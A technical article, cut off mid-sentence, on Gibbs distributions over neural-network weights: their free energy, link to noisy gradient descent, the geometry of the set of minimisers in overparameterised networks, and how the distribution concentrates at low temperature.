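# Low-Temperature Limits of Gibbs Distributions over Neural-Network Parameters

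## Gibbs distributions over network weights

A Gibbs distribution assigns each state a probability that falls exponentially with the state's energy. It comes from statistical mechanics, where it describes a physical system at a fixed temperature. At low temperature the system is almost always near its lowest energy, and at high temperature it passes through many states. Machine learning researchers apply the same formula to neural networks, where a state is one complete setting of the network's weights and the energy is the training loss, which measures how badly the network with those weights fits its training examples.

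A Gibbs distribution spreads probability over all of a network's weight vectors, whereas ordinary training returns only one. It gives more probability to vectors that fit the training data well, and a parameter called the inverse temperature sets how much the fit counts. Researchers use it as an idealised model of noisy training, for Bayesian inference, and to prove that a trained network will do well on new data. Low temperatures matter most for large networks, because a network with more weights than training examples usually has a continuum of weight vectors that reach the same lowest loss, and the loss alone does not distinguish between them.

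### The definitions

Write θ for the vector of all d weights and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. For n training examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), the squared loss is

L(θ) = ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)².

Other losses fit the same scheme, and all that follows takes L to be zero or positive. The prior π is a fixed probability density over weight vectors that makes no reference to the training data. A common choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and some variance s². The inverse temperature β is a non-negative number, and T = 1/β is the temperature. The Gibbs distribution then has density

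p_β(θ) = exp(−β L(θ)) π(θ) / Z(β), where Z(β) = ∫ exp(−β L(θ)) π(θ) dθ.

The partition function Z(β) normalizes the distribution. It is the average of exp(−βL) over weights drawn from the prior, so it lies between 0 and 1, and the free energy F(β) = −log Z(β) is never negative. At β = 0 the loss has no effect, so the distribution is the prior, Z = 1 and F = 0.

The ratio of the densities at two weight vectors equals the ratio of their prior densities times exp(−β × the difference in loss). At β = 100, if the prior densities are equal, a weight vector whose loss is higher by 0.05 has a density about 150 times lower. Two weight vectors with equal loss keep their prior ratio at every β.

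In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) define a Gibbs distribution in general form as any base distribution reweighted by exp(−Ψ), where Ψ is any function that makes the normalising integral finite. Here the base is π and Ψ is βL, and the integral is finite because π is a probability density and L is not negative. Some work drops the prior and integrates over all of weight space, in which case the integral can diverge. Gong, He and Shen (2025) note in *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* that a finite Z typically requires the loss to grow without bound as the weights go to infinity, and many network losses do not.

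### A Bayesian posterior with adjustable noise

Suppose that each label is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The likelihood, which is the probability of the labels given the weights, is then (2πσ²)^(−n/2) exp(−L(θ)/σ²). By Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood by the prior and normalising gives the posterior, which is the Gibbs distribution with β = 1/σ². A low temperature therefore corresponds to assuming that the labels contain almost no noise.

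The same calculation gives F a statistical meaning. The evidence is the probability that the model, prior included, assigns to the observed labels, and minus its logarithm is F(β) + (n/2) log(2π/β). The second term does not involve θ, so it has no effect on the distribution over weights, though anyone who compares noise levels by their evidence has to include it. For classification the bookkeeping is simpler. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) takes the loss to be the average of minus the log-probability of each correct label and sets β = n. The Gibbs distribution is then the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and F is exactly minus the log evidence. (The n appears because that loss is an average over examples and not a sum. Switching from a sum to an average multiplies β by n and changes nothing else.)

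Statisticians often reach other values of β by tempering, which means raising the likelihood to the power 1/T. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026) point out in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* that with Gaussian noise, the tempered distribution is still an exact posterior for the same model with noise variance Tσ². In classification there is no noise variance to rescale, so the tempered distribution is a posterior only in a looser sense. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats that looseness as an advantage, because the Gibbs form needs a loss and a prior, and both still make sense when the assumed likelihood is wrong.

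Tempering leaves the prior fixed, whereas the "cold posterior" of the Bayesian deep-learning literature raises the likelihood and the prior together to the power 1/T. A Gaussian prior of variance s², raised to the power 1/T, is a Gaussian of variance Ts², so the prior narrows as fast as the likelihood sharpens. As T → 0, a cold posterior with this prior therefore concentrates on the minimisers of the loss plus a fixed squared-norm penalty, which in general do not minimise the loss itself. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) studies cold posteriors on three image-classification datasets, at temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The approximation method and the temperature usually affected performance more than the choice among four families of prior did. Because each method only approximates the posterior, these results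 are weak evidence about the exact distribution at any temperature, and they do not bear directly on tempering with a fixed prior.

### The long-run law of noisy gradient descent

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent in continuous time with Gaussian noise added at every instant:

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + (1/β) ∇log π(θ) dt + √(2/β) dBₜ,

where Bₜ is Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. With a Gaussian prior the middle term is −θ/(βs²) dt, a weight decay that pulls every weight toward zero.

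The Gibbs distribution is the equilibrium of gradient descent with noise. Suppose many independent runs have density p(θ). Gradient descent moves them downhill at velocity −∇V, where V = L − (1/β) log π, while the noise spreads them from dense regions to sparse ones. The net flow of probability is −p∇V − (1/β)∇p. It is zero everywhere when ∇log p = −β∇V, and hence when p is proportional to exp(−βV) = exp(−βL) π. Gong and colleagues note that this equilibrium is unique under mild conditions.

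The factor 1/β in front of the weight decay keeps the prior fixed as β grows, whereas a decay of constant strength would correspond to a prior that tightens. Harel and colleagues scale the decay this way. They also treat a case without decay, where the weights stay inside a box by reflecting off its walls and the stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−βL) times a uniform prior on the box.

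Practical algorithms take finite steps. A step of size η moves θ by −η∇V and adds Gaussian noise of variance 2η/β to each weight. The resulting long-run distribution differs slightly from the Gibbs distribution unless an extra accept-or-reject step corrects it. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a popular variant, also estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples. Knowing the long-run distribution of any of these algorithms does not establish whether the algorithm gets close to it within a realistic training time.

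### The best trade between loss and distance from the prior

The Gibbs distribution is also the solution of an optimisation problem over distributions. For a distribution q over weights, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖π) is the average under q of log(q/π). It is zero when q equals π and positive otherwise. Among all distributions q, the Gibbs distribution is the unique minimiser of

β E_q[L] + KL(q‖π),

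where E_q[L] is the mean loss under q. The proof takes one line. Since log p_β = −βL + log π − log Z(β), substitution gives, for every q,

β E_q[L] + KL(q‖π) = F(β) + KL(q‖p_β).

The last term is never negative and is zero only at q = p_β, so the minimum is the free energy. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives this proof. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) traces the formula from a 1959 textbook exercise by Kullback, through Donsker and Varadhan's general version of 1976, to Zellner's rediscovery of it in statistics in 1988.

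The identity explains why the distribution does not collapse onto one best weight vector at any finite β. A point mass has infinite divergence from a continuous prior, so some spread always pays. The identity also yields upper bounds on F, because any q will do. Let v(ε) be the prior probability of the region where the loss is at most ε, and take q to be the prior restricted to that region. Its divergence from π is log(1/v(ε)), and so

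F(β) ≤ βε + log(1/v(ε)).

The free energy is low when a sizeable share of the prior lies on weights that fit well. At large β the best ε is small, so the important quantity is the rate at which that share shrinks as ε goes to zero.

Alquier's interest is in generalisation, that is, in how the loss on new data compares with the loss on the training set. For a loss between 0 and C per example, now averaged over the n examples, he proves a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all q at once. The expected loss on new data is at most

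E_q[L] + βC²/(8n) + (KL(q‖π) + log(1/δ))/β.

For a given β, the Gibbs distribution minimizes the right-hand side. But the middle term grows with β, and the bound becomes vacuous once β is well above n. Large networks reach their lowest training losses in that range of β.

### The free energy and the mean-loss curve

Write E_β[L] for the mean loss under the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature β, and Var_β(L) for the variance of the loss. Differentiating the integral that defines Z gives Z′(β) = −∫ L exp(−βL) π dθ, which is −Z(β) E_β[L]. Dividing by −Z gives the first identity:

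F′(β) = E_β[L].

A second differentiation gives Z″/Z = E_β[L²]. Since F″ = (Z′/Z)² − Z″/Z, the second identity is

F″(β) = −Var_β(L).

A variance cannot be negative, so the mean loss never rises as β increases. Since F(0) = 0, the free energy F is the area under the mean-loss curve from 0 to β. Knowing this curve is therefore enough to find F without computing the d-dimensional integral Z.

Both identities are well known in physics. In the statistical-physics study *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025), partial derivatives of a free energy give the training loss and the generalisation error. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) compares the variance to a heat capacity, which in physics is the variance of the energy times β². That paper and *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning*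 (2025) both define the free energy as −log Z(β)/β. With that definition, the two identities hold for −log Z but not for the free energy, so it is easy to lose a factor of β when moving between papers.

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026) used the area F(β) to bound test error in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*. When a weight vector has zero training loss, the log of its Gibbs density relative to the prior is F(β). For a loss between 0 and 1, a draw from the Gibbs distribution with zero training loss therefore has, with probability at least 1 − δ, an expected loss on new data of at most 2(F(β) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. With n = 2,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, an area of 100 gives a bound of about 0.11.

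The bound stays informative at low temperature because most of the area can come from small β. Maurer and colleagues trained a network with 400,000 weights on 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, once with the true labels and once with random ones. At large β the training errors were low in both cases. At small β the error fell much faster for the true labels, so the area was smaller and the bound on the test error tighter. In a larger run with 8,000 true-labelled examples, the training error dropped from 0.5 to 0.17 by β = 500 and to 0.1 by β = 1,000, on a grid that went up to 64,000. (Their β multiplies the average loss per example.)

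The guarantee does not directly apply to these runs because it assumes draws from the exact Gibbs distribution, which the noisy training only approximates. To compensate, Maurer and colleagues rescaled the area by a factor fitted on random labels, where the true error is known to be one half. The resulting bounds stayed slightly above the test error, but the rescaling depends on an assumption that they justify only for a simplified linear model.

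### A network with two weights

A very small network shows most of what can happen at low temperature. It has one input, one hidden unit with no activation function, and one output, so that f(x) = uvx with θ = (u, v). The only training example is x = 1 with label y, and the loss is

L(u, v) = (uv − y)²/2.

When y = 1, the loss is zero exactly on the hyperbola uv = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. *Get rich quick* (2024) derives the same hyperbola from a symmetry of the network, whose output doesn't change when one weight is multiplied by a non-zero number and the other is divided by it. The loss rises more steeply around some points of the curve than others. At a minimiser, the matrix of second derivatives has rows (v², 1) and (1, u²), with eigenvalues 0 along the hyperbola and u² + v² across it. The second eigenvalue is 2 at (1, 1)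 and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so the valley is much narrower at (10, 0.1). *Product-Stability* (2026), which studies gradient descent on losses of this form, notes that the curvature has no upper limit along the curve.

When y = 0, the loss is u²v²/2, and its minimisers are the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. At the point (u, 0), the curvature across the axis is u². At the origin, every second derivative is zero, so no quadratic approximation describes the loss there. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the same function, up to the factor ½, as its simplest example of a singular loss.

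With independent standard Gaussian priors on u and v, the integral over u has a closed form, and Z reduces to an average over v alone:

Z(β) = E_v[(1 + βv²)^(−1/2) exp(−βy² / (2(1 + βv²)))].

This makes the identities easy to check. Under the prior, the mean loss is (1 + y²)/2, which is 1 for the hyperbola and ½ for the crossing lines. For the crossing lines at β = 100, the mean loss falls to about 0.0034 and F rises to about 1.41, of which β times the mean loss contributes 0.34 and the divergence from the prior contributes 1.07.

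As β grows further, we can ask where on the set of minimisers the probability goes, how F grows, and when the standard formulas for both hold. Every point on the hyperbola has zero loss, so the density ratio between two points stays at its prior value. But the valley is far wider around (1, 1) than around (10, 0.1), and a region's probability depends on its width as well as its density. The lowest loss is zero for both labels, so the mean loss falls toward zero, while the area under its curve, and so F, keeps increasing at a rate that depends on the shape of the loss near its minimisers. The standard formulas come from replacing the loss with a quadratic across the set of minimisers. That step fails at the origin when y = 0, and when y = 1 it must account for a valley that extends to infinity.

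## The set of minimisers of an overparameterised network

The quadratic approximation fails where the lines uv = 0 cross, so it matters whether the minimisers of a larger network resemble those lines or the hyperbola uv = 1. For almost all labels they resemble the hyperbola, but the exceptions include some labels used in practice.

### Counting equations

For a network with d weights and k outputs, let G(θ) be the vector of its nk outputs on n training examples, and let y be the vector of labels. The squared loss ½‖G(θ) − y‖² is zero exactly when G(θ) = y, so interpolating the data means solving nk equations in d unknowns. If the equations were linear and independent, the solutions would form a flat space of dimension d − nk. With 400,000 weights, one output and 2,000 examples, that dimension is 398,000.

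When equations are nonlinear, subtracting the number of equations from the number of unknowns can give the wrong picture of the solution set. For one equation in two unknowns, this count predicts a curve. But u² + v² = −1 has no real solution, u² + v² = 0 has exactly one, and the solutions of uv = 0 form two crossing lines.

### A theorem for almost all labels

Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, showed that such failures are exceptional. The theorem assumes distinct inputs, more weights than examples, a squared loss, and outputs that are smooth functions of the weights, which a smooth activation function guarantees. Any architecture will do. The conclusion for one output is that the set of weights with zero loss is a smooth submanifold of dimension d − n, possibly empty, and possibly only after an arbitrarily small change to the data. With k outputs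 the dimension is d − nk. (The zero-loss set is M whenever the network can interpolate. When it cannot, M is the set of weights with the lowest positive loss, and the theorem does not describe it.)

The proof uses the Jacobian J, the nk × d matrix of derivatives of G. A label vector y is a regular value of G if J has rank nk at every θ with G(θ) = y. A label vector that no weights can produce is regular because there is no θ to check, so the theorem has to allow an empty set.

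Suppose y is regular and θ is a solution. Then some nk columns of J form an invertible matrix, so the implicit function theorem expresses the corresponding nk weights as smooth functions of the other d − nk. Near θ, the solution set is the graph of these functions, and so a smooth surface of dimension d − nk. By Sard's theorem, the values of a smooth map that are not regular have volume zero in the space of label vectors. If y is not regular, there are therefore regular values arbitrarily close to it. Cooper replaces y with one of these and keeps the inputs the same.

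Sard's theorem for a map from d dimensions to nk dimensions requires d − nk + 1 continuous derivatives, so two or three derivatives are not enough for a heavily overparameterised network.

A small change of labels can also have a small effect. The two-weight network has G = uv and J = (v, u), so J has rank 1 except at the origin, and 0 is the only label that is not regular. Changing the label from 0 to 0.01 turns the crossing lines into a hyperbola, but the curvature of the loss across the hyperbola is only 0.02 where it is closest to the origin. At inverse temperature β, typical values of uv are of order 1/√β, so the Gibbs distributions for the two labels are nearly the same until β approaches 10,000. The theorem determines the shape of the zero-loss set, but not how low the temperature must be before that shape matters.

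### When the zero-loss set is not empty

Whether a network can interpolate depends on its architecture. Cooper proved that it can when it is a feedforward network whose last hidden layer has at least n units and whose activation is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. For one hidden layer the construction is explicit:

1. Choose a direction a in input space along which the n inputs have distinct projections a·xᵢ, and number the examples in increasing order.
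2. Give every hidden unit the input weights a, and place the threshold bⱼ of unit j just below the projection of example j.
3. Unit j is then silent on examples 1 to j − 1 and active on example j. The matrix with entries σ(a·xᵢ − bⱼ), where σ is the activation, is triangular with a non-zero diagonal, so it is invertible and some output weights fit any labels.

A deeper network can pass the projections up to its last hidden layer and do the same there. If the activation is also smooth, the two results together show that the zero-loss set is a non-empty manifold of dimension d − n, again up to a small change of the data. The combined result does not cover ReLU, which has a kink, or tanh and the sigmoid, which are not zero for negative inputs. Smoothed or truncated versions of these activations do qualify.

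The width condition is far from necessary. For 2,000 images of 784 pixels and one output, the construction uses 2,000 hidden units, but three units already give 2,359 weights and biases, more than the number of equations. Cooper (2020), in *The Critical Locus of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, expects but does not prove that interpolation becomes possible long before the last hidden layer reaches width n. *Approximation and interpolation of deep neural networks* (2023) proves non-emptiness for another class of feedforward networks.

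If a very wide network's last hidden layer has linearly independent activations on the n examples, then the output weights alone can fit any labels, as Cooper shows, and the derivatives with respect to those weights give J its full rank nk. No change of labels is needed at such a point. Cooper also quotes a theorem that, for certain analytic activation functions, the weights without this independence have volume zero. But M has volume zero too, so the theorem does not rule out that M passes through them.

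### The Hessian on the minimum set

Write e = G(θ) − y for the vector of errors. Differentiating the squared loss once gives ∇L = Jᵀe, and differentiating again gives

∇²L = JᵀJ + Σₐ eₐ ∇²Gₐ,

where a runs over the nk outputs. At zero loss every eₐ is zero, so the Hessian is exactly JᵀJ. Cooper writes the loss without the factor ½, which makes it 2JᵀJ.

The d × d matrix JᵀJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the tangent kernel JJᵀ, which is nk × nk. If J has rank nk, the Hessian therefore has nk positive eigenvalues and d − nk zeros. The directions with eigenvalue zero are those along which no output changes to first order, and they are the tangent directions of M. The remaining nk directions are normal to M, and the loss curves upward along them. So where M has codimension nk, J has full row rank exactly when the normal Hessian has no zero eigenvalue.

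For uv = 1 the tangent kernel is a single number, JJᵀ = u² + v², which is at least 2 on the hyperbola. It equals the eigenvalue found earlier for the direction (v, u), across the hyperbola.

The qualification about codimension is needed. Take f(x) = uvwx, with three weights, and the examples (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both equations reduce to uvw = 1, so M is a surface of dimension 2, although d − nk = 1. The second row of J is twice the first, so J has rank 1, but the loss still has positive curvature in the one normal direction everywhere on M. J lacks full row rank only because one equation is redundant. If the second label becomes 2.01, no weights fit both examples, so the zero-loss set is empty, as the theorem allows, and the minimisers of the loss move slightly, to uvw = 1.004. More generally, Rebjock and Boumal (2023), in *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, show that if the rank of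 J is constant near the solution set, that set is a manifold whose codimension is the rank, and the normal Hessian is positive definite.

The formula JᵀJ for the Hessian holds only on M, and only for losses that are quadratic near their minimum. A sum of |eₐ|³ or |eₐ|⁴ has the same zero-loss set, but its Hessian there is zero. Cooper notes that earlier measurements on trained networks found mostly near-zero Hessian eigenvalues, some positive ones and a few small negative ones. The many near-zero eigenvalues fit the theorem. The Hessian cannot have negative eigenvalues at a minimiser, so training must have stopped before reaching one, at a point where the term with eₐ still contributes.

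### Networks with kinks

The most common activation, ReLU, is max(0, z), which is not differentiable at 0. Each pattern of which units are active on which examples defines a region of weight space, and inside each region G is a polynomial. Sard's theorem therefore applies in each region, and because there are finitely many regions, the exceptional labels still have volume zero. For almost all labels, the solution set is smooth inside each region but can have corners where regions meet.

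The network f(x) = max(0, ux) + b, with the single example x = 1 and y = 1, has such a corner. Its solutions form a line that bends at u = 0, with b = 1 for u ≤ 0 and b = 1 − u for u > 0. The tangent kernel jumps from 1 to 2 there. For almost all labels, M meets the boundaries between regions only in lower-dimensional sets, so the corners make up a negligible share of M.

Exceptional labels can make the solution set more irregular when the network has a ReLU. With f(x) = v max(0, ux) and the same example, the solutions are the branch of uv = 1 with both weights positive. If the label is 0, the solutions are the half-plane u ≤ 0 together with the ray v = 0, u > 0. M then has pieces of different dimension, and J is zero throughout the half-plane.

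### Labels from a smaller network

In a standard theoretical set-up called teacher–student, a small "teacher" network produces the labels and a larger "student" network of the same kind learns them. The labels then lie on a thin set in the space of all label vectors, and there is no reason to expect them to be regular values.

Luo, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, work through a case with six weights. The student is a₁exp(w₁·x) + a₂exp(w₂·x) with inputs x in the plane, and the teacher is a single unit ā exp(w̄·x). The student can copy the teacher exactly in two ways. Both units can have input weights w̄, with a₁ + a₂ = ā, which gives a line of solutions. Or one unit can copy the teacher while the other has output weight 0 and arbitrary input weights, which gives a plane. There are two such planes, one for each choice of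 the copying unit, and the line meets each in one point. All these solutions fit the teacher's outputs on any number of examples.

The rank of J follows from writing out its columns. For five or more examples with inputs in general position, it is:

| Solutions | Dimension | Normal directions | Rank of J |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line (units share w̄) | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Either plane, away from the line | 2 | 4 | 4 |
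| The two meeting points | – | – | 3 |

On the planes the rank equals the number of normal directions, so the normal Hessian is positive definite. On the line the rank is two less than that number. This is because shifting w₁ and w₂ in opposite directions, in proportions that keep a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ fixed, moves the weights off M without changing the output to first order, and the loss grows only as the fourth power of the shift.

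This happens while the network is still overparameterised. With five examples and six weights, counting equations suggests a curve of solutions, which is correct for almost all labels. For the teacher's labels, however, the solutions include two planes and a degenerate line. With three examples or fewer, J has full row rank at every exact copy of the teacher, so the solution set is regular there. Regularity therefore depends on the number of examples as well as the presence of a teacher. Luo and colleagues compute the thresholds for general widths.

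For a student with h hidden units, a teacher with h₀ and inputs of dimension p, the pieces of the set of minimisers are flat and have dimension (h − q) + (q − h₀)p, where q is the number of distinct input-weight vectors among the student's units. Once there are enough examples to isolate a piece, the normal Hessian is degenerate everywhere on it if q < (h + h₀)/2. These results require an analytic activation whose power series has a non-zero constant term, infinitely many odd terms and infinitely many even terms. The exponential meets these conditions, as do the sigmoid and tanh after almost any horizontal shift.

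If a teacher's units can each be matched in only one way, a student of the same size has one isolated solution for every reordering of its hidden units. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that adding one unit per layer connects all these solutions. For two-layer networks, the resulting set is a connected union of flat pieces, each with at least as many dimensions as there are extra units. The paper calls this union a manifold, but pieces that cross do not form a manifold in the sense Cooper's theorem uses.

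Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, found a similar degeneracy for ReLU units. They studied the expected squared loss over Gaussian inputs, which amounts to using an infinite training set. The student and teacher each sum their hidden units without output weights, and the teacher's weight vectors are orthonormal. Averaging over inputs removes the kinks, so this loss is twice continuously differentiable wherever every student unit has a nonzero weight vector.

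When the student and teacher networks have equal widths, the minimisers are isolated and every Hessian eigenvalue at a minimiser is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), about 0.09. If the student has one extra unit, the minimisers include every way of splitting a teacher vector v into αv and (1 − α)v, and the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue at points arbitrarily close to each minimiser where the loss is differentiable.

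The direction responsible is the one from the previous example, which moves the two halves by εu and −εu, with u perpendicular to v. The student's output changes only for inputs whose projection on v is of order ε. The change there is of order ε, and such inputs have probability of order ε, so the expected squared error is of order ε³, compared with ε² at a regular minimum.

It is debatable how far these cases apply in practice. Real labels do not come from a small network with the student's activation, and independent Gaussian noise on each label makes the label vector regular with probability one. But as in the example with label 0.01, noise much smaller than 1/√β barely changes the distribution. A network with many more units than it needs for a nearly exact fit can therefore behave, over a range of temperatures, as if its minimum set had the teacher's degenerate geometry.

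### Class labels

Classification data raise the same problem in a simpler form. When people train a classifier with squared loss, they usually code the classes as 0 and 1 or as −1 and 1. For n examples there are finitely many such label vectors, and a finite set has volume zero, so Sard's theorem permits every one of them to be exceptional. The coding can decide the matter: in the two-weight network the label 0 gives crossing lines and the label −1 gives a hyperbola. (If the outputs pass through a sigmoid, the labels 0 and 1 are out of reach and the loss has no minimiser, as with cross-entropy on separable data.)

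One can compute the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at any interpolating weight vector. If it is positive, the implicit function theorem shows that M is a manifold of dimension d − nk near that point, whether or not the labels are typical. Other parts of M may still have crossings.

### The local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

Much of the literature on noisy training assumes a condition on the gradient in place of one on J. A loss satisfies the local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality at a minimiser θ* if there is a constant μ > 0 such that

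L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖² / (2μ)

for all θ in some neighbourhood of θ*. The gradient may be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, which excludes saddle points near θ* as well as very flat valleys.

For an interpolating network with squared loss, the inequality holds near θ* if J has full row rank there. Since ∇L = Jᵀe, we have ‖∇L‖² = eᵀJJᵀe. If every eigenvalue of JJᵀ near θ* is at least μ, then ‖∇L‖² ≥ μ‖e‖² = 2μL. In the two-weight network with label 1, ‖∇L‖² = 2(u² + v²)L, and u² + v² is above 1 wherever uv is above ½, so μ = 1 works along the entire hyperbola. The same formula holds with label 0, but u² + v² goes to zero at the crossing, so no positive μ works near it.

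Rebjock and Boumal proved that for a twice continuously differentiable loss, the inequality holds near θ* exactly when the minimisers near θ* form a manifold and the Hessian is positive definite in the normal directions, a condition known as the Morse–Bott property. *Optimal local linear convergence of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method for C² functions* (2026) uses this equivalence to analyse an accelerated form of gradient descent.

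One direction follows from a Taylor expansion. Near M the loss is about ½vᵀHv and its gradient is about Hv, where v is the displacement normal to M and H is the Hessian. If the normal eigenvalues of H are at least μ, then ‖Hv‖² ≥ μ vᵀHv, which is the inequality.

The other direction is harder, but it is easy to see why the inequality excludes a crossing. It implies that the loss grows at least as fast as (μ/2) × (distance to M)². Where two lines of minimisers cross, the Hessian is zero along both lines. Because it is positive semidefinite, it is then zero on the whole plane they span. But in a direction between the lines, the distance to M grows in proportion to the distance from the crossing, so quadratic growth would need positive curvature.

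The argument needs second derivatives. Rebjock and Boumal give a function with only a continuous first derivative that satisfies the inequality, although its minimisers form a cross. So for a ReLU network on finitely many examples, the inequality alone does not guarantee that the minimisers form a manifold. Safran and colleagues showed that the inequality fails for their loss at every differentiable minimiser once the student has an extra unit. According to several analyses of much wider networks, which Rebjock and Boumal list, it holds over a large part of weight space.

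The inequality is far more restrictive when it must hold on all of weight space. Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock showed that a smooth loss satisfying it globally must have the form L* + ‖φ(θ)‖², where the Jacobian of φ has full row rank at every point. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, extended this to a weaker condition, in which μ may shrink as the loss grows but must stay positive below every fixed loss level.

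The weaker version fails even for the two-weight network with label 1. The origin is a saddle point with loss ½, so the inequality holds on the set where the loss is at most c for any c < ½, but fails at c = ½. Gong and colleagues assume the local inequality around each connected piece of M, a bounded set of local minimisers, a loss that grows without bound, and no critical points away from M other than strict local maxima. They deduce that M is a single compact manifold without boundary. The network's hyperbola of minimisers is regular at every point, but it has two branches and is unbounded, and the saddle at the origin violates their condition on critical points.

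## Concentration on the minimisers and the limiting distribution along them

As β grows, the Gibbs distribution puts nearly all of its probability on weights whose loss is nearly the lowest possible. This holds for almost any loss, whatever the shape of M, but the regularity of M affects how the probability spreads out along M in the limit.

### A bound that needs no regularity

Let L* be the infimum of the loss, and write P_β for probability under the Gibbs distribution and P₀ for probability under the prior. For every ε > 0,

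P_β(L ≥ L* + ε) ≤ exp(−βε/2) / P₀(L ≤ L* + ε/2).

The left-hand side is the integral of exp(−βL) against P₀ over the region where L ≥ L* + ε, divided by Z(β). On that region exp(−βL) is at most exp(−β(L* + ε)), and the region's prior mass is at most 1, so the integral is at most exp(−β(L* + ε)). The weights with L ≤ L* + ε/2 contribute at least exp(−β(L* + ε/2)) P₀(L ≤ L* + ε/2) to Z(β). Dividing the first estimate by the second gives the bound.

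The proof does not require the loss to be differentiable, continuous, or to attain its infimum, so it covers cross-entropy on separable data, where M is empty. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) proves a version without a prior for any measurable loss that is bounded below and for which exp(−L) has a finite integral over weight space. The integrability condition takes the place of the prior because it ensures that the region of nearly minimal loss has finite volume.

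For the two-weight network with label 1 and standard Gaussian priors, the prior density of the product uv at 1 is about 0.134. With ε = 0.01, the denominator of the bound is the prior probability that uv lies within 0.1 of 1, which is about 0.027. The bound therefore guarantees a loss below 0.01 with probability 99% once β reaches about 1,650. The true threshold is about 330, so the bound is loose by a factor of about five.

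The denominator can be very small in a large network. If the gradient of L is Lipschitz with constant A, the loss at distance r from a minimiser is at most L* + Ar²/2, so the ball of radius √(ε/A) around the minimiser lies inside the region whose prior mass is the denominator. The ball's prior mass scales as the d-th power of its radius, so the β that this argument requires grows roughly in proportion to d. *Rapid mixing for Gibbs measures in Riemannian manifolds* (2026) does a similar calculation for losses on a compact Riemannian manifold, and requires a β that is polynomial in the dimension and logarithmic in the manifold's volume and in A.

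### Loss, location, and the distribution along M

People often say that the Gibbs distribution "concentrates on the minimisers", which can mean three things. The first is concentration in loss, which the bound above establishes. The second is concentration near M, meaning that the probability of being farther than any fixed distance from M goes to zero. The third is convergence along M, meaning that the Gibbs distributions converge weakly to one particular distribution on M, that is, the mean of every bounded continuous function of the weights converges.

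Concentration in loss does not imply concentration near M. Take a single weight with a standard Gaussian prior and the loss L(θ) = θ² exp(−2θ²). The only minimiser is 0, but the loss also falls to zero as θ goes to infinity. The region near 0 where L ≤ ε has prior mass of order √ε, while the region far from 0 where L ≤ ε has mass of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, which is much larger. The probability therefore moves away from the minimiser as β grows. This cannot happen if, for every δ > 0, L exceeds L* by at least a fixed positive amount, which may depend on δ, at all points farther than δ from M. The hyperbola uv = 1 meets this condition although it is unbounded.

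Concentration near M does not imply convergence along it either. Suppose a continuous loss has two minimisers A and B, and the prior density is the same near both. Let the set near A where the loss is at most ε have length √ε, and let the corresponding set near B have length √ε (3 + sin(log ε)). The share of the probability near B then oscillates between about 70% and 79%, and it completes a cycle each time β grows by a factor of about 535. There is no limit. (This loss grows at a quadratic rate around B but has no second derivative there.)

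If the Gibbs distributions converge weakly and L is continuous, the limit must be supported on M. For every ε > 0, the region where L > L* + ε is open and its probability goes to zero, so the limit gives it probability zero.

The distribution along M is also far more sensitive to errors in the loss than concentration near M is. Replacing L by L + h/β, for any bounded function h, leaves the distribution concentrated near M but multiplies its density along M by exp(−h), up to normalisation. At β = 10,000, an error of 0.001 in the loss can change the relative density of two points by a factor of about 22,000. But the distribution still concentrates near M under any error that shrinks to zero uniformly as β grows, however slowly.

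In *When Scores Learn Geometry*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) found the same separation in diffusion models, which generate data by learning the gradient of the log-density of noise-blurred data. When the data lie on a manifold and the noise has standard deviation σ, the distance to the manifold enters the log-density at order 1/σ², while the distribution along the manifold enters only at order 1. Errors in the learned gradient that grow more slowly than 1/σ² as σ → 0 still allow the samples to concentrate on the manifold, though possibly with an arbitrary distribution along it. To recover the right distribution, the errors must vanish.

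### Hwang's theorem

The classical result on convergence along M comes from Hwang (1980), who in *Laplace's Method Revisited* recast a method for approximating integrals as a statement about weak convergence of probability distributions. The conditions below follow the restatement by Hasenpflug, Rudolf and Sprungk (2022) in *Wasserstein convergence rates of increasingly concentrating probability measures*, for the case where M is in one piece:

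- M is a compact smooth manifold without boundary, of codimension c.
- L is smooth near M, and at every point of M all c eigenvalues of the normal Hessian are positive.
- Outside every tube around M, L exceeds L* by a positive margin.
- The prior density π is continuous and positive on M.

Under these conditions the Gibbs distributions converge weakly to a distribution on M. Its density with respect to surface measure (length on a curve, area on a surface) is proportional to

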